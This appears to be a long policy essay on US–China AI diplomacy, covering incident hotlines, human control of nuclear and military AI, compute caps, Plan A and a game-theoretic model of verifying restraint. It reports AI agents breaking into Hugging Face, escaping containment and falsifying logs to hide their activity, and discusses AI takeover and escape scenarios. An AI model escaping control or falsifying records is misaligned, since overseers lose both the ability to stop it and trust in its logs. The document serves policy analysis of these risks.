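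Singer makes a similar argument about misuse. A model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can do catastrophic harm anywhere, so neither government can contain the danger alone. He would limit the talks to extreme risks and begin with how to test for them. Each side would withhold specialised knowledge, for instance in biology, that could help someone build a weapon, and American companies would advise their government on what it could safely reveal.

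*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, gives a less friendly account of Beijing's motives. It argues that the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and that a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders feel they have their own laboratories under control and worry more that an American company, pressed by investors, will rush out a model. Beijing would then have a selfish reason to ask how Washington controls its companies.

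Chinese writing for Chinese readers offers some support for that guess about private fears. In 2021, two years before the governments agreed to discuss AI, analysts at China's National University of Defense Technology warned in a military journal that fast AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear systems could increase the pressure to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, according to the Jamestown Foundation, another Washington think tank. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Neither the article nor the plan is likely to have been written just to embarrass Americans.

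### Parallel restraint

Matt Sheehan of Carnegie calls discussions "parallel" when neither government makes its own precautions depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander adopt the idea, using as their model the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but not the policy itself, which each had its own reasons to follow.

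If Beijing put an AI system in charge of launching missiles, Americans would be in greater danger, but handing their own missiles to a machine would only add a second way for a false alarm to start a nuclear war. If Beijing kept its promise to leave humans in control, an American machine could still start a war by mistake. Human control is the better choice for the United States either way, so it can stick to it without knowing what Beijing has done.

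The argument is strongest for the final decision to launch and weaker for the steps before it. AI can also sort satellite data, judge whether an attack is under way and suggest responses. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that these uses may give leaders false confidence in the information they receive, a problem the 2024 statement does not address. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025) points out that both countries also say little about how they use AI in nuclear command.

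Each country's restraint in these earlier stages may depend on the other's. If China used AI to shorten the time between detecting a threat and acting on it, American commanders would have less time too, and might feel they had to automate in response. The Chinese analysts' warning applies especially to a country that would launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming missiles landed.

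Conventional weapons raise the same difficulty. Bessent said of the November understanding on military AI that human involvement in major operations has "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reported. That is easy to accept for the decision to start a war. But a drone that fires without waiting for a person may beat one that waits, so a military might give up such drones only if its rival did. Shared interest is therefore a much stronger argument for human involvement in the decision to start a war than in each decision to fire.

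Safety research may be a better candidate for parallel action. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their latest work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) and on controlling models. It argues that the United States might gain from publishing some of this work even if China published nothing, because Chinese laboratories could use it to make their models safer. Many of those models are open, so people who use them elsewhere would benefit too. The Center also says that better control techniques give no lasting competitive advantage, though a company that sells reliable AI agents might disagree.

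Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, believes the two countries can work together on research, incident reporting and red-team tests without aligning their regulations, as the Americans and Soviets did on nuclear safety. He made this argument in China Daily (ITIF, *China US can compete and cooperate on AI*, 2025).

### What confidence-building measures can do

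The political scientist Erica Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks (2026), thinks people should judge the new dialogue and incident channel as confidence-building measures rather than a weak form of arms control. Such measures appeal to rivals who both want to avoid accidental war, and American and Soviet leaders adopted several after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

During a crisis, modest safeguards can give officials a way to explain an event before the other government assumes the worst. In quieter times, they create routines that make unusual behaviour easier to notice. If Washington always gave notice of a certain kind of AI test and one day did not, Beijing would have reason to look more closely. Lonergan doubts that confidence-building would deter a government bent on aggression, but she thinks departures from expected behaviour could give early warning of it.

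According to Lonergan, the September arrangements do not slow either country's research or change the balance of power in AI, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. Governments can also easily abandon such arrangements. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. Diplomats may also come to value the meetings for their own sake and lose sight of the danger they were meant to reduce.

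Lonergan still prefers these measures to waiting for a treaty. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, and she sees little interest among the great powers in another. Governments are also reluctant to limit a technology whose military value they cannot yet estimate. Yet the risk of accidents already exists. She cites a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. In such a case, a line to Beijing would help only if someone doubted the report enough to call.

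### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

In September 2026, two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published more specific ideas in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, sets out their recommendations.

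Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack. Jiang would likewise forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own or deciding to use nuclear weapons.

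This rule fits the logic of parallel restraint well, because no American president would want a program to attack China's nuclear forces without orders, whatever Chinese programs were allowed to do. Both countries could still order such an attack, so their militaries would give up little. Spying is the harder case. If an AI agent enters a nuclear command network only to gather information, its owner may not consider that an attack, but the defenders would see an intruder and could fear that an attack was under way.

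Jiang also proposes protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. Self-interest supports some forms of protection more than others. Both sides would give up little by banning AI from attacking a power grid without human orders. But a promise never to attack the grid would remove an option that military planners may want in a war. They would probably give it up only if the other side made the same promise and they had some reason to believe it.

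His third proposal is a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, the two countries could use the same words for very different practices. One military might have a person approve every target, while another might give someone watching a screen ten seconds to object, or have someone set the rules in the morning and let the system run all day. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *AI X Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025), experts who met to discuss AI in nuclear command noticed this problem. Four of the five major nuclear powers had endorsed human control, but they had no agreed understanding of what it means in practice.

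Jiang's last idea is a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He worries about a chain of automatic responses in which one country's defensive AI reacts to suspicious activity, the other country mistakes the reaction for an attack, and retaliation begins before anyone has worked out what happened. Over a hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last message may be the most useful, since a government will often know no more than that in the first hour.

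Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. China's Foreign Ministry already handles AI in its arms control department, while in Washington the work is spread across the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. Jiang's military hotline would be separate from the incident channel the two presidents agreed to in September, which is so far a civilian one.

### How the incident channel could work

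For now the channel is just an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff, according to Yang's *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026). Bessent has said the channel is meant for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, and that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

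Karson and Koh, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offer the most detailed public design in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. They propose a voluntary civilian channel for sharing technical facts about accidents, theft and misuse by non-state actors. Officials would use it routinely in quiet periods so that it would work in an emergency. They would not use it to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy.

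OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide their activity. A good test of this design is how it would handle the same kind of break-in at a comparable platform in China. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Christopher LaRoche has asked how Washington or Beijing would show that a similar incident between them was not a deliberate attack.

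The American government would first have to find out that AI agents had escaped. An AI company could know for days before any official did, which is why Paul Triolo calls for domestic reporting rules. A useful report would cover when the agents escaped, which systems they reached, whether staff had stopped them and which records they could have altered. Before the September talks, the Trump administration floated the idea of asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about AI-linked cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress considers that insufficient.

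A company also has reasons to delay reporting. After the Hugging Face incident, state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI, and any firm that expects the same will want its lawyers to read a report before officials do. A reporting rule would probably have to set a short deadline and treat early disclosure more leniently.

American officials would next have to decide whether to tell Beijing, and the answer would depend on which threshold they used. Karson and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is needed. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, while Triolo suggests that unauthorised access by an AI agent in either country could be enough. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate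 AI threats* describes another possible test, whether the other government could mistake the event for an attack.

| Proposed trigger | Hugging Face break-in as it happened | Same break-in at a Chinese platform |
|---|---|---|
| Serious physical or economic harm (Chan) | Probably no notice | Probably no notice |
| Danger to life or property needing an urgent, large-scale response (Karson and Koh) | Probably no notice | Probably no notice |
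| Unauthorised access by an AI agent in either country (Triolo) | Notice | Notice |
| Act the other side could mistake for an attack (Tom's Hardware) | No notice | Notice |

The two thresholds that depend on damage would probably miss the kind of case that made people want a channel. Triolo's trigger would catch it but might also produce so many alerts that officials stopped reading them. The possibility of a mistaken response is a better guide to when to give notice, although American officials would have to guess how an event looked from Beijing. Agreeing in advance on a list of systems where any intrusion calls for notice would make that guess easier.

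Someone in China must then receive the message. Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests frontier models under agreements with the main laboratories. The Foreign Ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that assesses models before release, could run the Chinese end. Karson and Koh prefer civilians because political disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first. Calls on the existing defence telephone link also require 48 hours' notice.

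Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University writes that Chinese officials do not want to communicate with Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Karson and Koh hope that notices could go straight to technical staff without first going up the political chain. That seems more realistic for receiving a warning than for answering one. Each notice should therefore contain enough for Chinese engineers to act on even if nobody replies. Sisson would still send anything involving nuclear command or similarly critical systems quickly to the leaders.

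The falsified logs make it hard to decide what the notice should say. If Washington relayed OpenAI's first account and Chinese engineers found different traffic on their own servers, an honest mistake would look like a lie. The Americans should say which facts come from records the agents could not have altered, and mark the rest as uncertain. They would need to share the network addresses the agents were using and the signs that would help engineers recognise the agents, but they could withhold the model's weights, the prompts used in the exercise and any unrepaired flaw in other American systems.

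Those technical details might also make American assurances more believable. In the hospital case, a government that had ordered the attack would give the same assurances as one that had not, but it would be less willing to tell the victim how to block it. If Chinese engineers followed the American instructions and the intrusion stopped, Beijing would have some evidence of good faith that did not depend on anyone's word. The evidence would fall short of proof, because an attacker could sacrifice one operation to protect another.

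Karson and Koh would exclude clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state from the channel, but a government under attack does not know at first which kind of incident it faces. The two governments would have to use the channel for any serious AI intrusion, then move the discussion elsewhere if the evidence indicated that senior officials had ordered it.

The two governments could practise on the real Hugging Face case. The Center for American Progress recommends giving Chinese officials a technical briefing on it and letting them ask questions. Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks an honest account of what Americans are seeing would be a powerful way to influence China. Much of the embarrassing information is already public, so the rehearsal would carry little added risk.

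### Objections to modest measures

Critics say these measures restrain no one. Lonergan would agree, and so would MacCarthy and Schonander, who want the dialogue to remain a technical exchange for now and would put off red lines until the two sides have built some confidence. The measures can still be useful, just as a fire alarm is useful even though it does not make a building less flammable. The criticism is stronger if leaders treat a hotline as proof that they have dealt with AI risk and do nothing more.

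Yang objects that hotlines suit nuclear weapons better than most AI risks. A handful of states own nuclear weapons, keep them in known places and control them through chains of command, but most AI risks have none of these features. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, Chinese models' share of traffic rose from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September. If a criminal in a third country altered one of the open models among them and lost control of it, neither Washington nor Beijing would have a company to question.

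This is a gap in any system that relies on company reports, although the channel could still carry warnings about such cases. An early argument for an AI hotline, published in Lawfare in 2024, described a hypothetical case in which China discovers strange behaviour in an advanced system built by a third country's laboratory. Such a warning might be the easiest to send, because the sender would have no failure of its own to admit.

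Another worry is that the two sides may use the same words to mean different things. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab points out that "loss of control" can mean several things in China. In a post before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV asked Washington to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress sees that as an opening and would start with a narrow definition that both sides could widen later. A suspicious American might reply that Beijing could classify anything inconvenient as competition.

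Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is one of two parallel lists, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams used the lists to show each side exactly what the other means by a term, without forcing agreement on definitions. That is enough for a conversation, because knowing that the two sides use a term differently removes most of the danger. An incident channel needs more, because the official on duty has to know at once whether an event counts. Concrete examples would help there more than definitions. Good ones to settle are those raised by Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund and has asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify.

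The objection that incident reports reveal weaknesses is harder to dismiss. A rival notified about an escaped agent learns that a company's containment failed, and perhaps how capable its unreleased models are. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Withholding technical secrets helps, but a rival can benefit just from knowing that a failure occurred. A government will report a failure anyway when silence looks worse, which is likely once the rival has seen the intrusion and is deciding how to respond. A government is much less likely to report a near miss inside an American laboratory that nobody in China has noticed. The channel would therefore probably work best for incidents that are already visible and least well for unnoticed near misses, which could teach the most.

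American officials also fear that Beijing would demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Karson and Koh answer that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both believe they need it. They see signs of that belief in Washington's reaction to Mythos and in Xi's repeated calls for systems to warn of technological risks. The argument holds only while both governments are about equally worried, because one that became much less worried than the other could start demanding concessions.

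The Center for American Progress believes shared interest can take the two countries beyond warnings and research exchanges. It wants them to discuss "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the development of the most advanced models so that safety work can catch up. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had urged this in an open letter. Bessent gave the obvious objection on 8 September, that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Keeping nuclear weapons under human control never depended on the other side doing the same. But a government that slows its laboratories while its rival speeds ahead may end up worse off than if it had done nothing, so a shared fear of losing control would not be enough to keep both sides to an agreement, and each would want a way to check that the other was complying.

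## The case for binding limits checked by verification

Supporters of binding limits want the United States and China to restrict how fast either country develops frontier AI, under an agreement that would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. They think a hotline, which carries news of an accident after it has happened, would be too late in the worst case, because a system far more capable than its operators might escape their control for good.

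Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the starkest version of this case in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. They argue that companies are not on course to solve alignment before someone builds superintelligence, and that AI may soon automate AI research and compress years of progress into months. They write that many experts put the chance of human extinction at around 10 percent, a risk no government would accept from a nuclear plant. Opinion is more divided than that suggests, because 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences in a 2023 survey they cite saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, so most presumably thought it less likely. But a government that put the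 chance at 2 percent would still have reason to consider what a limit might look like.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

The draft would stop progress toward superintelligence for as long as safety work requires, possibly decades. Its central limit is on the size of a training run, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval.
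- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors check that they use only permitted methods.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft prohibits training altogether.

These thresholds are so low that DeepSeek and OpenAI could not legally repeat training runs they have already completed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could still use existing models. Scher and colleagues set the thresholds cautiously because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous.

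To enforce the cap, the member countries would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. They would also move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need years to reach the prohibited level.

The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer, because better algorithms would undermine a limit on computation. They have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the legal maximum would produce a model that once required 81 times as much computation. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was equivalent to about two years of ordinary improvement. If research continued, inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller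 groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Enforcing the research ban would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and on the number of people with the necessary skills being small, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. Penalties would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and could escalate to other means of disrupting a dangerous project. The draft doesn't specify those means, but they could presumably include sabotage or force. Such threats are credible against a small country but much less so against either founder, for whom the real penalty would be that the other founder started racing again.

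Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for all this does not exist. They propose to start with confidence-building and transparency and add restrictions in stages, so the September incident channel could serve as an early step. Governments might lift the limits once alignment researchers had many years of success, experts agreed that the methods worked, and controls on misuse were strong.

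### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a different plan, called Plan A, on 9 July 2026. It is written as a year-by-year story that runs to 2040. In its announcement, *AI 2040*, the group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had not acted.

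Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the plan at length. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, wrote some of the scenario himself. He explains that American leaders make only good choices in it by assumption, while other governments pursue their own interests and cheat when it pays. The agreement develops in this order:

1. In the late 2020s, after several alarming AI releases, the American president proposes joint regulation and China accepts. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country declares its compute and the whole world pauses new training runs, while existing models keep working.
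2. During long negotiations, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the old ones. The plan's authors expect to find 98.5 percent of them. The chips go to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other side's auditors can inspect.
3. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. Private companies still build and sell the models.
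4. In the mid-2030s development stops again, at AI about as able as the most brilliant people. These systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres from which they should be unable to escape.
5. Around 2040, if the alignment work has succeeded, governments give trusted AI the final say over a few critical powers, and superintelligence follows.

The last step includes an AI that could refuse an unjustified order to launch nuclear missiles. That would be hard to reconcile with the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

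Under Plan A, a country that breaks the deal would lose the computing power built under it. Each government could hold kill switches for the other's newer data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build data centres in Mongolia, and China could build them in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's territory, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

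The analogy with nuclear deterrence is poor. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive a first strike, whereas these data centres are designed to be easy to destroy. In a false alarm, each side would have a reason to strike or seize the data centres first. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* adds that the plan lets both countries accumulate huge amounts of compute and a public stock of algorithms they have agreed not to use. Anyone who broke the rules might use both to reach superintelligence within a week, leaving very little time to use a kill switch.

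| | Draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Training | No run above 10²⁴ FLOP | A pause, then a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Research | Ban on work that leads toward superintelligence | Publication of frontier training methods |
| Chips | Monitoring of any group larger than 16 H100s | Inspected data centres for nearly all chips |
| Governance | US–China Executive Council, open to expansion | Joint US–China regulation, with other countries close to observers |
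| Penalty | Sanctions, then escalating disruption | Destruction of newer compute |
| Length | As long as needed, perhaps decades | Until about 2040 |

The plans differ mainly over how long a deal could last. Scher and colleagues think alignment may take decades and that a five-year pause might not be enough. Alexander expects a long standstill to collapse, as arms control between the United States and Russia has, and notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a defence by one of its authors, rates such a breakdown as a bigger risk than a secret project. The Iranian case supports that ranking, since the deal ended when the United States walked out, which inspectors could not have prevented. But history is a weaker guide to what happens after a deal collapses, because a ten-year deal is only worth having if ten years is enough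 to make AI safe, and neither group can show how long that will take.

### Two countries with unequal shares

Only a few countries need to join a limit on AI at the start. By one account from May 2026, the United States and China together hold about 90 percent of frontier compute. Only a few companies, including Nvidia and China's Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. That would give the two governments time to bring others in by offering access to AI services and threatening sanctions.

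Alexander describes the chip factories outside the two countries as lying in client states "kept on very short leashes", but the most important ones belong to TSMC in Taiwan, which Beijing claims and Washington arms. Sending Chinese auditors into a Taiwanese chip factory would itself be a diplomatic problem.

The two countries' shares of that 90 percent are also unequal. McGuire's 2 percent estimate for China's relative output of AI computing power covers only new production, not the foreign chips China already has, but the gap is wide on any measure. As a simplified example, if the United States had ten times China's compute and both countries gave up half, the ratio would stay at ten to one and China would have agreed to be second. If both accepted the same limit, set at China's level, the United States would have to shut down nine-tenths of its capacity and China would give up nothing.

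A cap on each training run, as in the draft agreement, falls between the two. Both countries could build equally large models, so the American advantage at the frontier would disappear. But the United States could run far more copies of them, which could do more research, write more software or plan more cyberattacks. Plan A's common ceiling has the same weakness, and Plan A recognizes that equal models would not keep the economies equal. If AI made the American economy grow by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the American economy's size relative to China's would increase ninefold in ten years. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that both governments monitor, which extends the agreement from data centres to much of the future economy.

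### What each side would pay

The United States would give up its lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They also expect losses for industry and financial markets, and a risk that inspections would expose secrets. American companies have invested on the assumption that models will keep improving. They could still sell access to existing models, but many of the data centres they are building would lose their main purpose.

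China has less frontier work to stop than the United States, but it would have to abandon more of its plans. Companies short of chips can compete by finding more efficient algorithms, and the draft would ban much of that research. Both plans would also bring foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres, and joint control of chip production would extend to the domestic industry that Beijing is building to escape American pressure. Alexander thinks China would accept Plan A because it is losing the race and would be better off with a tie that both sides enforce. That is plausible if Chinese leaders also think they are losing. A tie is worth less to them if they think they can catch up, as McGuire believes they do.

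Both populations would also wait longer for whatever better AI might bring, such as new medicines. Plan A is meant to shorten this wait by letting development continue. Its co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that the aim was to spread the change over perhaps a decade instead of a single year (*First look*, 2026).

### The September call to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies took up the idea of slowing down, previously discussed in think tanks. The employees' open letter in July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Its signatories, who included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disagreed about what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because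 he preferred a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and called for slower improvement in AI models. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since roughly that summer, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly aligned agents could attempt. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He asked frontier companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

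He suggested several levels of agreement for the talks with China, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). They start with a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, then testing before release, and, hardest of all, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

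The companies appear to have had no joint text to sign. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

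Companies slowed down very little. Before the call, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training on new models after the summer's hacking incidents, but they largely restarted once they had strengthened their safeguards, the Center for American Progress reports. In late November Anthropic announced that it had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also imposed a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to build the next one. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The same article quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, a company acting alone can delay only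 briefly without falling behind, which was the original argument for an agreement.

Beijing was already accusing Washington of using a "Cold War playbook" to hold back Chinese AI, and the companies' proposal "did not go over well in China", according to the NPR report on KPBS. Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

Trump rejected the slowdown too, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His administration did take up part of Amodei's domestic programme. A White House accord with the industry recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). But at the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported. He called the technology "almost completely good", but said it had some bad elements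 and needed watching. Verified limits would need an international body with real powers over American companies, and it is hard to see how he could accept one without reversing himself.

### Containment and political support

The Chinese suspicion that a slowdown is meant to contain China has some basis in what Anthropic has published. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership*, released in May during Trump's visit to Beijing, credits export controls with holding Chinese laboratories back and sets out how America could stay ahead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists in his September essay that a slowdown must not let China overtake and that the chip controls should stay. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. Amodei's answer is that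 authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That may persuade Americans, but it gives Beijing no reason to sign an agreement.

Beijing has much less reason to call the two detailed plans containment. The draft agreement gives up the American lead and directs its export controls mainly at countries that don't join, and Plan A promises that neither country will come out ahead. The same terms make the plans harder to sell in Washington, where even those who favour a slowdown, like Amodei, want to keep the lead.

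Advocates concede that binding limits lack political support but say a crisis could change that quickly. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that crises bring real change, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes it. The shift in Washington and Beijing after Anthropic announced Mythos gives this some support, although it produced only a dialogue and a hotline, which is far less than admitting inspectors. A crisis could also reduce support for limits if either government blamed the other for it.

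A plan also needs a procedure for deciding what to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A lacks one, though it explains in detail how each government would see the other's compute. Raising a common ceiling would require Washington and Beijing to agree repeatedly that the next level was safe. The draft's Executive Council gives them a place to do this, but a council of two rivals can easily deadlock. Deadlock would leave the limits in place under a halt, but under Plan A it would block the progress that is supposed to keep both sides in the deal.

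### Open models and secret projects

Neither government can recall a model that people around the world have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues therefore propose limiting new training, assuming that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous. If one were, they warn, governments would also have to control how people run models, which would be far more intrusive. They judged in 2025 that their draft agreement would work if governments adopted it then. Since then, AI agents have broken into outside companies and, by Amodei's account, begun to accelerate AI research, which the agreement was meant to prevent. The agreement's low training thresholds may therefore come too late, especially if developers can keep improving released models with little extra computation.

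Critics also fear that tracking chips would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that ordinary devices are too weak to matter. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on them would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. That answers the fear for now, but it won't if algorithms improve too much. The draft's controls on researchers are harder to defend this way. The draft acknowledges the potential for abuse but argues that a private company with sole control of superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

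A secret project is the most direct threat to the side that keeps its word. Plan A assumes that China hides 1.5 percent of its chips from inspectors and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. It calculates that a project that small would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and sets its timetable accordingly. If inspectors missed 10 percent instead, or a hidden laboratory found a much better algorithm, the honest side would have less time than it thought.

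## Whether cheating could be detected in time

McGuire says nobody could verify an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement around inspections because they expect the parties to distrust each other. McGuire and Scher's team disagree about what inspectors could see and how soon. A simple repeated game shows how soon inspectors would need to detect cheating.

### The repeated game

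Suppose that in each period, perhaps three months long, the United States and China each choose either to restrain AI development or to race. Five quantities decide whether restraint lasts:

- R is the payoff to each side when both restrain.
- T is the payoff to a side that races in secret while the other restrains.
- P is the payoff to each side when both race.
- d is the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one.
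- k is the number of periods before the honest side catches the cheat, after which both race for good.

T is the largest of the three payoffs and P the smallest. A government that keeps the agreement earns R in every period, and because later periods count for less, this adds up to R/(1 − d). A cheat earns T for k periods and P from then on, a total of [T(1 − dᵏ) + P·dᵏ]/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement pays at least as well when

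dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If R = 3, P = 1, d = 0.9 and T = 5, the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ about 0.48, cheating could go undetected for six periods and still leave the cheater worse off than restraint would. Raising T to 20 increases the right-hand side to 0.895, so restraint holds only if cheating goes undetected for no more than one period. If T = 25, the right-hand side is 0.917, and restraint fails even if inspectors detect the cheating after one period.

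Inspectors could be equally quick in all three cases, but governments differ in how much they expect to gain from a secret lead. Belief in a decisive lead therefore matters as much as the quality of inspection. For anyone who takes literally Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", T is very large. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* applies the same reasoning to a weaker deal, in which each country only declares its largest training runs in advance. A leading country that expected its advantage to become permanent would have no reason to join even that deal.

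Fear of the race, by contrast, lets an agreement survive slower detection. If T stays at 25 but both governments think racing is so dangerous that P is −10, the right-hand side falls to 0.63, and the agreement can survive four periods of undetected cheating. Evidence that convinced leaders of the danger could therefore help an agreement as much as better sensors.

The model assumes that the honest side can still return to an even race after discovering the cheat, which a decisive lead would prevent. It also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they had a 5 percent chance of doing so in each period, and every alarm ended the agreement, the agreement would last 20 periods on average even if nobody cheated. The model also assumes that both governments have the same payoffs and a fixed amount of patience, although an American president may care little about what happens after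 leaving office. Good inspection makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because if each government expects the other to race, both will.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) drops some of these assumptions and models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower gets about four-fifths of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, a follower that began cheating after one year would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that began after two years would need only 5.7. Inspectors who took ten months to discover a secret project would find it in time if it began at the start of the agreement, but not if it began a year later.

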